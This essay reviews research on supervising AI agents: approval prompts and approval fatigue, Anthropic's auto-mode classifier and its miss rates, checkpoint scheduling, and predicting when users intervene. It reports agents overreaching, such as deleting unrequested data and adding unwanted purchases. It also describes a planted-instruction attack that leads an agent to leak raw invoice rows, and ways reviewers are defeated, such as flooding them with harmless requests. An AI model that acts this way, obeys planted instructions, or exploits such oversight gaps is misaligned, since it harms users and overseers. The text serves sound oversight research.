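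An agent can keep its user involved by stopping whenever it makes a choice. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an Excel agent that does this. The researchers first tried a simpler prototype with eight participants. It advanced one step per click, described each step in plain language and highlighted the cells it had changed.

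Participants liked stepping through the work but didn't learn enough from it. Four of the eight said the logic was hidden behind the values in the cells. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how the correction would affect later ones. All eight wanted something like a "second pair of eyes", because they often didn't know what to question. They could see every step and take as much time as they liked, so their difficulty was recognising errors.

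Pista therefore stops when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps, and it groups minor operations. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula, where its inputs come from and where the results go. The user can ask about a step or correct it. If the correction affects later steps, Pista creates a new branch and keeps the old one for comparison. Before starting, it also lists the assumptions it has inferred from the request so the user can change them.

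Sixteen participants then did one financial task with Pista and another with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and wrote a summary:

| Measure | Pista | Review after the agent finished |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points covered when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Average length of a prompt, in words | 12.9 | 27.6 |

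Pista's clearest benefit was that participants understood the agent's work better. They explained it in significantly more detail after using the tool, and could correct it with much shorter instructions. They also found about one extra issue every three sessions, but Sabouri and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, and the count includes issues that the tool detected. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good.

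Sabouri and colleagues conclude that participants caught errors which a later review would have missed. Their evidence is mainly what participants told them. One described a formatting decision they wouldn't have thought to verify, and five said the list of assumptions helped them notice discrepancies they would otherwise have missed. These accounts are credible and fit the findings of Endsley and Kiris. But the list appears before the agent starts work, so part of the benefit came from reviewing the plan rather than watching the agent carry it out.

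Being involved could also make people less careful. One participant trusted Pista more, so they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Checking less may be sensible if the earlier checks were good, but the finished work met only about half the requirements. Frequent stops also risk approval fatigue, in which people read each request less carefully as requests accumulate.

### Watching while doing something else

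People delegate tasks partly so that they can do other work, and many will want several agents running at once. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler case, in which each of 30 participants solved arithmetic problems while one agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had instructed the agent to put two errors into each column of 16 entries for participants to catch.

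Each session lasted eight minutes. Participants gained 3 points for a correct spreadsheet entry and lost 12 for a wrong one. They gained or lost 1 point for each arithmetic answer. They worked without an agent, with an agent that reported in an ordinary chat window, with that agent plus a small always-visible window of text summaries, or with Sidekick.

Sidekick's small window also contains a screenshot and a coloured status signal. Another model compares the screen before and after each action to check whether the action worked. The signal turns yellow after more than three failures in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. At red, Sidekick pauses the agent. When the user comes back to the agent's window, Sidekick replays what happened while they were away, with a spoken or written summary.

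| Measure | Chat only | Chat and text summaries | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet errors per session | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent on the agent per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Sidekick cut errors by nearly half compared with chat alone, and participants did no worse at arithmetic. They didn't watch the agent significantly more or less, so the improvement came from what they learned when they looked. Their total score was also higher, at 162.6 against 148.3, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

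Many participants credited the coloured signal, but it can't easily explain the whole result. An isolated wrong score would probably not produce more than three failures in a row, so the signal could stay green while the agent entered it. The replay and the marks on recently edited cells seem better suited to catching such errors, and one participant described checking the cell the agent had just finished. Chang and colleagues tested the features together, so their separate effects are unknown.

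The text summaries show how a status display can mislead. The summary window stayed the same colour throughout, and one participant said this "made it seem everything was fine". Another found it impossible to read the text while calculating. On average, people with these summaries scored slightly below those who had only the chat, although they had more information.

The switching times allow a rough estimate of how much time supervising several agents would take, although nobody in this experiment supervised more than one. If each switch was one visit to the agent, chat users spent about 170 of their 480 seconds on these visits, or 36% of the session. Sidekick users spent about 22%. At those rates, supervising three agents with chat alone would take more than the whole session, as would supervising five with Sidekick. More reliable agents would need fewer visits, but they would also encourage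 more complacency than the agent in this experiment, which had two errors planted in every column.

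## Approving actions one at a time

Answering an approval prompt takes a few seconds of attention, rather than the whole afternoon that watching live can take. To answer well, the person has to know what the action will do and whether it falls within what they asked for. A prompt such as "Pay €38 for two tickets, Saturday, 11:30" makes both fairly easy to judge. Most prompts in current products give less information. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, compared approval designs and found that the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line, which they rank among the least informative.

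### What the prompt leaves out

Programmers use the command `make clean && make` to delete old build files and recompile a project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one project in which this command deletes files that the computer can regenerate, and another in which it deletes the source code and its history. The effect depends on a file that the command reads, so the approval prompt would look the same in both projects.

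Sometimes even a full description of an action isn't enough for the user to judge whether to approve it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but approving the request would send the raw rows the user wanted to withhold.

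Hossain and colleagues tested how much extra information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests were malicious, and each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
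| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them may have helped too, but with 20 people per group the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description. Answering fifty of them at the median speed would take 28 minutes.

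### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its requests to act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in early 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97% that August. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue.

The approval rate alone can't establish this, because most of the requests are safe and a careful person would approve them too. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous prompts that the user refuses, and *f* the share of safe prompts that the user refuses. Then

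$$\text{refusal rate} = dc + (1-d)f$$

Suppose one prompt in 200 is dangerous. One user refuses every dangerous prompt and 2.5% of the safe ones. Another refuses only 13.6% of the dangerous prompts and 2.95% of the safe ones. Both approve 97% of all prompts, but the first user catches about seven times as many dangerous actions.

Approval rates are similar when the reviewer is software, which cannot get tired. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer that approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, according to OpenAI. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this reviewer as a separate agent that approves or denies actions at the edge of a restricted environment.

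Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they are willing to say no. But a plan is longer than a command and contains more to disagree with, and sending it back before work begins loses little time. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the mix of commands that still trigger a prompt may have changed.

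Users' settings are better evidence, because they show that users chose to stop being asked. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Skipping the checks can lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of harm to files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

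Developers also admit to approving actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often did this for at least one type of action. The figure was 61% among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was higher among people aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who weren't (43%). This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

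Tiredness isn't the only possible reason for repeated approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it may reflect habit or the need to keep work moving. A developer with a deadline may knowingly approve a prompt without reading it.

### One dangerous prompt per session

Measuring *c* directly requires showing people a dangerous action and seeing what they do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

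The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, a setting in which an automatic classifier decides instead of the user, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
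| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, the testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed (about 5%). Using both checks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic reports that testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline may reflect differences between testers as well as approval fatigue. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared or how many testers saw it late. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only the smaller part of the problem, because testers didn't stop about 83% of the dangerous commands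 that appeared early.

A bigger doubt is that the testers weren't protecting their own machines. If a command could wipe a research vendor's disposable computer, approving it and getting on with the paid task isn't obviously a mistake. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made some testers more careful, but probably not enough to offset this. So 13.6% is likely an underestimate for people working on their own projects.

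The measured rate would have to be a large underestimate to reverse the ranking, though. If half the testers who approved the command would have refused it on their own machines, people would have stopped it 57% of the time. To match the classifier, about seven in eight of those testers would have had to refuse it.

Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the test. It doesn't publish the planted commands, or say how often the testers or auto mode stopped safe actions in these sessions. The rate of wrongly stopped actions matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on the test. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than constant confirmation, but notes that 11% of the planted commands still got past auto mode and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

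### A game in which people caught two thirds

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The AI Marketing Collective's newsletter *Claude Code stops asking about most commands on Friday* (2026) pointed its readers to this independent test.

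The game has its own weaknesses. Its players chose to take part, nothing they approved could hurt them, and its author says it isn't an academic study. But it is much larger than Anthropic's experiment, its author wasn't selling an approval system, and it penalised players for blocking safe commands as well as for letting threats through.

It also shows which threats people miss. Players approved 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting the whole disk, and 35.0% of commands that tried to access things outside the task, such as a file of passwords. The command they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, although the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address. They also blocked a harmless command to clear out old build files 45% of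 the time.

The two results can be reconciled because the tasks differed. Players of the game were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task, and one dangerous prompt appeared without warning among dozens of ordinary ones. The game therefore mainly measures whether people can recognise a threat when they are looking for one, while the experiment also measures whether they look at all and care enough to refuse.

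A rough calculation can separate failing to recognise a dangerous command from failing to look or act. Players caught 88.3% of the obviously destructive commands. If Anthropic's testers could recognise a clearly dangerous command equally well, only about 15% of them (0.136 ÷ 0.883) both looked properly and chose to act on what they saw. The commands and the people differed, so the 15% is only a guess. But it suggests that teaching users to recognise dangerous commands would do little for those who have stopped reading them.

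Ordinary work is much closer to Anthropic's experiment in this respect, because real threats are rare. Players could be suspicious for a few minutes without much trouble, but a developer who blocked the clearing of build files nearly half the time would soon turn the prompts off.

### How the automatic classifier decides

Auto mode lets Claude Code read files and edit those inside the current project without a check, and sends riskier actions, such as shell commands, to the classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding. As in the browser, Claude looks for another way to do the task after a block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

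The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes the results because planted instructions usually arrive in them.

Anthropic's earlier tests used real actions by its employees' agents. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 cases of agents overreaching, for example by deleting something the user hadn't asked them to delete. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily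 agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Ambiguous requests make this much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version on requests with clear goals but unclear limits. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the miss rate was 81.0% across 128 scenarios, partly because agents could do damage through file edits that never reached the classifier. Ji and colleagues chose the scenarios to be hard, so this figure is not an estimate of the miss rate in daily use. But the museum request for a "Saturday morning" slot is ambiguous in much the same way.

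Anthropic called auto mode's classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every prompt carefully. It also said the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers or colleagues depend on).

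### Harm in real sessions

The planted prompts did no damage, so Anthropic also looked for damage in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 out of 10, which includes deleting rows from a live database, harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

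These are shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally dangerous. With different flagging rates, auto mode's real advantage could also be larger than it appears.

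Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic doesn't describe any adjustment for who they were or what they were working on. Anthropic advises approving actions by hand when working on live databases and using auto mode for safer jobs. If users follow this advice, serious harm will occur more often in manual sessions even if the prompts work well. Auto mode sessions may also run longer, which would give the agent more chances to do harm and make auto mode look worse than it is.

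Manually approved sessions could also include actions that no person saw. By June, 43% of active command-line users had standing permissions for programs such as Python, which let an agent run almost anything without a prompt. Auto mode suspends those permissions. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from actions that nobody was asked about. The comparison helps someone choose between auto mode and manual approval as people actually use it, but it provides little evidence about how auto mode compares with careful approval.

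### From commands to web pages

Approval prompts for browser actions can be easier to understand than those for shell commands, because most people know what buying a ticket means. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 participants who were asked to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

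| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| scalex.dev, coding game | About 34% | 66.3% | 45% for one harmless command |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |

People did much better in the three tests where bad requests were common. An ordinary browser task probably has few of them, so a real user may well do worse than Yan's participants. But cutting the number of prompts may not help. For another group in Yan's study, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. This group still stopped only 53.9% of the overreaching actions. Even without the model's filtering, eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

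The actions that participants let through were mostly plausibly helpful. Among those who approved actions one at a time, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it add $12 travel insurance, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may simply have wanted the insurance. Some users may likewise want a six-euro flexible ticket at the museum, so a payment prompt should list it separately and not just show the total.

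Automatic review may transfer less well to computer-use agents. A classifier that sees only the user's messages and the positions of the agent's clicks can't tell whether the agent chose "Saturday" or "Sunday". If it also reads the page, it is exposed to any instructions planted there. Developers can try a command in an isolated copy of a project and undo the result, as Wu, Chen and colleagues' system does, but an agent paying on a museum's website has no copy of the checkout to test the payment on.

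Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run a test that included browser tasks. The firm made 720 attempts to hijack Claude through planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode's classifier to prevent. The testers also used their own browser connection instead of Anthropic's Chrome extension.

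In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The 89% figure and the harm rates come only from Claude Code, and neither measures how often an automatic check would let an agent buy the wrong ticket.

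## Choosing when the agent should stop for a person

An approval prompt appears when the software classifies the next action as needing permission, which may not be the best moment for a person to look. In the museum booking, the agent might pick the wrong Saturday at step 6 but not ask for approval until step 20, the payment. If the user notices the mistake then, the agent has to redo fourteen steps. Stopping after every step would limit the rework to one step, but the user would have to answer twenty prompts to buy two tickets.

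Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem and calculate which checkpoints take the least time. They first watched eight people use three agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" than check every step.

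### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Most participants first compared the final screenshot with what they had asked for (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while the agent repeated everything from that point (redoing). Participants reached diagnosis in 35 of the 40 trials and correction in 33. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's description and its action. In one case, the activity list gave 4 July as the selected date, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

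The model by Zhou and colleagues puts a time on each stage:

- $p$ is the probability that the agent gets a step right, if all earlier steps were right.
- $c$ is the time a person needs to confirm the state of the task at a checkpoint.
- $d$ is the time needed to inspect one step during diagnosis.
- $f$ is the time needed to tell the agent what to fix.
- $r$ is the time the agent needs to redo one step.

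All of these can vary from step to step. If they are constant, and the user last verified the task at step $i$, the expected time added by making step $j$ the next checkpoint is

$$T_{i,j} = c + p^{\,j-i}\,V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} p^{\,m-i-1}(1-p)\Big[(m-i)d + f + (j-m+1)r + V_{m-1}\Big]$$

Each check takes the user time $c$. With probability $p^{\,j-i}$, every step since the last check was right, and the task continues from $j$. Otherwise, the first error is at some step $m$, and the user inspects $m-i$ steps and explains the fix. The agent then redoes steps $m$ to $j$, and the task continues from $m-1$, the last step known to be right. $V$ is the smallest expected time from a verified step to the end of the task, so it is zero after the last step. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the task, which takes the same time under every schedule.

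An algorithm chooses the checkpoints by working backwards from the end, where there is always a check. For each step, it compares every possible next checkpoint and keeps the fastest. Zhou and colleagues give a five-step example in which the agent's accuracy is 70% on the first two steps and 85% to 90% on the rest. A user who has just verified step 1 should check again after steps 2, 3 and 5. Checks are closer together where errors are likely, and further apart if confirming takes longer or if diagnosing and redoing are quick.

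The model assumes that each outcome is clearly right or wrong, that an error spoils all the later steps, and that the user reviews the steps in order because they don't know the task well. It also assumes the person at a checkpoint always notices an error. Participants in the first study missed errors in five trials, including two hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as wrong. One hotel cost slightly more but had better transport links. A 12:15 museum slot for someone who asked for "morning" is similarly unclear, and checking more often won't settle whether it is an error.

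### A 20-step task

Zhou and colleagues simulated an image-editing task with $p = 0.91$, $c = 10$ seconds, $d = 3$ and $r = 10$. The table applies those values to a 20-step task with fixed checkpoints. The table leaves out the time spent explaining fixes because every schedule has the same expected number of corrections, $20 \times 0.09/0.91$, or about two.

| Check | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total added | Total added if $p = 0.99$ |
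|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 220 s | 6 s | 20 s | 245 s | 205 s |
| After every five steps | 60 s | 16 s | 59 s | 135 s | 50 s |
| Only at the end | 30 s | 38 s | 208 s | 275 s | 39 s |

(The figures are rounded, so some rows don't add up exactly.)

A run without errors would take 200 seconds. At 91% accuracy, the job takes 445 seconds with a check at every step, 335 with a check every five steps, and 475 with a single check at the end. Checking every four steps would be about two seconds faster than every five, and either is much faster than checking at every step or only at the end.

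At 99% accuracy, checking at the end is the fastest of the three. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their 16-step version, where the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower and a single final check when it was 99%. Computer-use agents have improved since 2025, so the last column may be closer to what users now face on routine tasks.

"Time" here includes waiting. If the user can do other work while the agent redoes its steps, only confirming and diagnosing take up their attention. At 91% accuracy, checking at the end then takes 67 seconds of the user's attention, and checking every five steps takes 76. The case for intermediate checks therefore depends partly on whether the user has to wait while the agent redoes its steps.

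### Testing the schedule

Zhou and colleagues tested their checkpoint schedules on 48 people, using a simulated agent that worked at a fixed speed and made errors copied from real agents. Each participant supervised shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. A seventh trial contained no error.

The intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds with the final check to 229. Participants saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred the final check and two had no preference.

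The saving is smaller than in the worked example, where the task is longer and the agent makes about two errors instead of one. It came mostly from redoing less work. Participants could only wait while the agent worked, which took up 78% of the average trial.

The experiment supports some intermediate checking over none, but it gives less support to the algorithm's particular checkpoints, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test any other schedule with people. In their simulations, placing checkpoints at random was nearly as fast as the optimal schedule, provided the average number of checks was right. Every step within a task had the same accuracy, so there was little to gain from careful placement. Six in seven trials contained errors, and participants knew, like the players of the approval game, that their job was to find them.

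### When a step can't be redone

The formula treats every mistaken step as one the agent can redo in a few seconds. But if step 20 of the booking is a non-refundable payment, a check at the end comes after the agent has paid.

Suppose any mistake in the first 19 steps makes the tickets useless. With 91% accuracy per step and no check before payment, the chance of buying useless tickets is $1 - 0.91^{19}$, or 83%. Checking every five steps reduces this to 31%, because only steps 16 to 19 are still unchecked when the agent pays. If the tickets cost €38, the expected loss is then about €12. Another check just before payment would remove the risk if the user noticed every error. It would lengthen the job by only about five seconds on average, because it would also catch some mistakes sooner.

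For the more accurate agent, at 99%, a single check at the end is the fastest schedule in the table, but it comes too late to prevent a wrong payment, which has a 17% chance of happening. To address this, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding lost money and other harms to the cost of an error, and requiring checkpoints before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

A rough rule for a single checkpoint is to stop when

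$$q \times s \times L > k$$

where $q$ is the chance that something is wrong, $s$ the chance that the person would notice, $L$ the loss that stopping would prevent, and $k$ the cost of asking. For an action that the user can easily undo, $L$ is small. Closing a cookie banner fails this test at almost any error rate. A €38 payment passes it even if $q$ is 4% and the user notices only half of the mistakes, because the expected saving is 76 cents for about ten seconds of attention. With a fully refundable ticket, the loss would be a few minutes spent on a refund form, and the answer could go either way.

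*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which the agent should stop when its next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. Designers should decide explicitly how to supervise money transfers, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to other people. For low-risk navigation, a log and a later check may be enough.

The value of $s$ depends on what the checkpoint displays, as it did with approval prompts. An experiment in *SEAM* (2026) suggests the same, although it questioned agents instead of a person. The researchers copied the exact state of an agent that had reached the final review page of a task. One copy carried on as usual, while the other first had to answer whether to submit or stop. The question lowered the rate at which agents confirmed harmful actions by 5 to 12 percentage points and reduced completion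 of harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

Most of that improvement came from tasks where the review page showed the fact that made the action harmful. In these tasks, harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points. When the agent had read the fact in an email several steps earlier, asking changed almost nothing. A person who returns for the payment prompt is probably in a worse position than the agent, because they may never have seen the earlier page.

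### Four strategies on live websites

Checkpoints during a run can only catch problems that have already arisen or are about to, but a plan review can prevent some of them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants working on live websites. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved, and some relied on a plan.

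Agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve users' success at stopping such actions, once visible, by as much. The choice among the four strategies more reliably affected how many problems users faced than how well they corrected them.

This makes sense if plans work mainly by removing misunderstandings. A user who reads "Find a slot on Saturday 14th, any time before 13:00" can correct the date or the time before the agent opens the calendar. But the plan won't help the user notice, ten minutes later, that the agent clicked on Sunday. Zhu and Cai likewise point out that approving a high-level plan can't reveal an error in the details of a later action.

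The figures for stopping problems need careful interpretation because they can cover only runs in which a problem surfaced. A strategy that prevents problems leaves fewer cases in which to test its users, and those cases may be harder.

Suppose that in 100 runs without a plan, 40 go wrong, half of them in obvious ways and half subtly. Users stop 80% of the obvious problems and 20% of the subtle ones:

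| Invented example | Obvious problems | Subtle problems | Stopped | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a plan | 20 | 20 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 |
| With a plan | 5 | 15 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 13 |

Users are equally vigilant in both rows. The share of problems they stop falls from 50% to 35% because the plan removed most of the easy cases, yet fewer problems get through. This share is also uncertain in small samples. If users stop 10 problems out of 20, the true share could plausibly be between 30% and 70%. So the weaker result for stopping problems doesn't show that plans make people worse supervisors, and the total number of problems that get through is a better measure of a strategy than the share that users stop.

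No strategy scored best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in how much users trusted the agent, and these depended on the context. Chen and colleagues also conclude from what participants told them that having the controls to intervene wasn't enough, because users also had to recognise when a decision was needed. This is a reason to prefer a few well-marked stops over constant access to a pause button.

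### When people choose to step in

Another approach is to record when users choose to interrupt an agent and train software to stop at those points. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for this purpose, called CowCorpus. Twenty people each did 20 web tasks, ten set by the researchers and ten of their own choice, with an agent they could pause or override at any step. This produced 400 recorded runs and more than 4,200 actions.

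The researchers grouped participants by how often they intervened, how much they did themselves, when they did it, and whether they gave control back:

| Style | Interventions | Timing | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Few or none | No typical point | The agent finished most tasks alone |
| Collaborative | Selective and short | Earlier in the task | The user returned control to the agent |
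| Hands-on | Frequent, with many steps | Fairly late | The user and the agent alternated |
| Takeover | Infrequent | Late | The user usually kept control |

The researchers set the clustering program to find four groups among only 20 people, so other styles may exist. It is also unclear how much work the participants did. The total of 1,476 human actions is 35% of all steps, but the per-task averages that Guo and colleagues report imply only about 500.

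Participants stepped in to correct wrong clicks, break the agent out of loops, and take over at menus and captchas it couldn't handle. Some stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat. Others discovered their preferences while the agent worked. A participant who asked for toothpaste might not think to name a brand until the agent picked a different one. Reviewing the agent's plan wouldn't reliably catch this, because the user didn't yet know the brand was worth mentioning.

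Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene, leaving out the hands-off group because those users never intervened. The reported accuracy gains of 61.4% to 63.4% are in percentage points and start from a very low base. The better model rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. But users intervened at only about one step in seven, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would also have scored 85.3%.

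The published scores imply that the model correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions in the 251 test steps, missed 29, and raised 8 false alarms. That is better than never asking, and half of its requests came at the right step. But an agent that used it to decide when a person needs to look would miss nearly four fifths of the steps where people chose to intervene.

The researchers also put their prediction models into a working browser agent, which paused only when the models predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the same agent without the predictions. Twelve of the sixteen had never used the earlier version. The ratings covered things like effort and sense of control, not whether users caught more mistakes.

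Another problem is that a model trained on when users intervene learns nothing from the errors they overlook. If most people miss a pre-ticked insurance box, the training data will label that page as one where the agent should continue. Predicting interventions could make an agent less annoying, but a safety checkpoint needs data on when users should have stepped in.

### Plans, risk and fixed intervals

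People who use agents for work already combine several of these methods. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it and reviewed the results. The interviews don't show which method prevents the most harm, but the methods deal with different errors, so it makes sense to choose them by the task.

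Plan review catches misunderstandings before the agent acts on them, and Claude Code users seem to engage with it, since they reject 39% of plans. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence for plan review in computer use. It offers little protection against problems that arise after approval, such as misplaced clicks, preferences the user discovers only later, and changes of plan that the agent doesn't mention. For a two-minute task, reading the plan may also take longer than fixing the result.

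Approval by risk directs the person's attention to the actions where a mistake would do the most harm, and it is the only one of these methods that guarantees a stop before an irreversible step. One participant in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) wanted the agent to ask permission before any sensitive action. But someone has to decide which actions are sensitive, and the original mistake often occurs in one that isn't. Clicking the wrong Saturday, for example, does no harm until the agent pays. A stop before payment will catch that error only if the prompt shows the date and the user reads it.

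Classing more actions as risky can make the system less safe if it sends the reviewer too many of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this effect when it models the reviewer as someone who tires. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before the dangerous one. The list of mandatory stops therefore has to be short. Each stop also needs somebody to answer it, so Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which emails a reviewer about suspected prompt injection, ends the run if no reply arrives in time.

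Stopping the agent at fixed intervals requires no judgment about risk, and it lets a person catch errors that build up through steps that each look harmless. This suits long, repetitive work such as copying 200 invoices into a spreadsheet, where a misread column would spoil every row that follows. For such work, the first check should come early, since Zhou and colleagues found the largest savings on early errors, and later checks can be further apart if the agent keeps getting the rows right. But fixed intervals are set without regard to what the agent will do next, so it may stop halfway through filling in a form and then submit the form unchecked.

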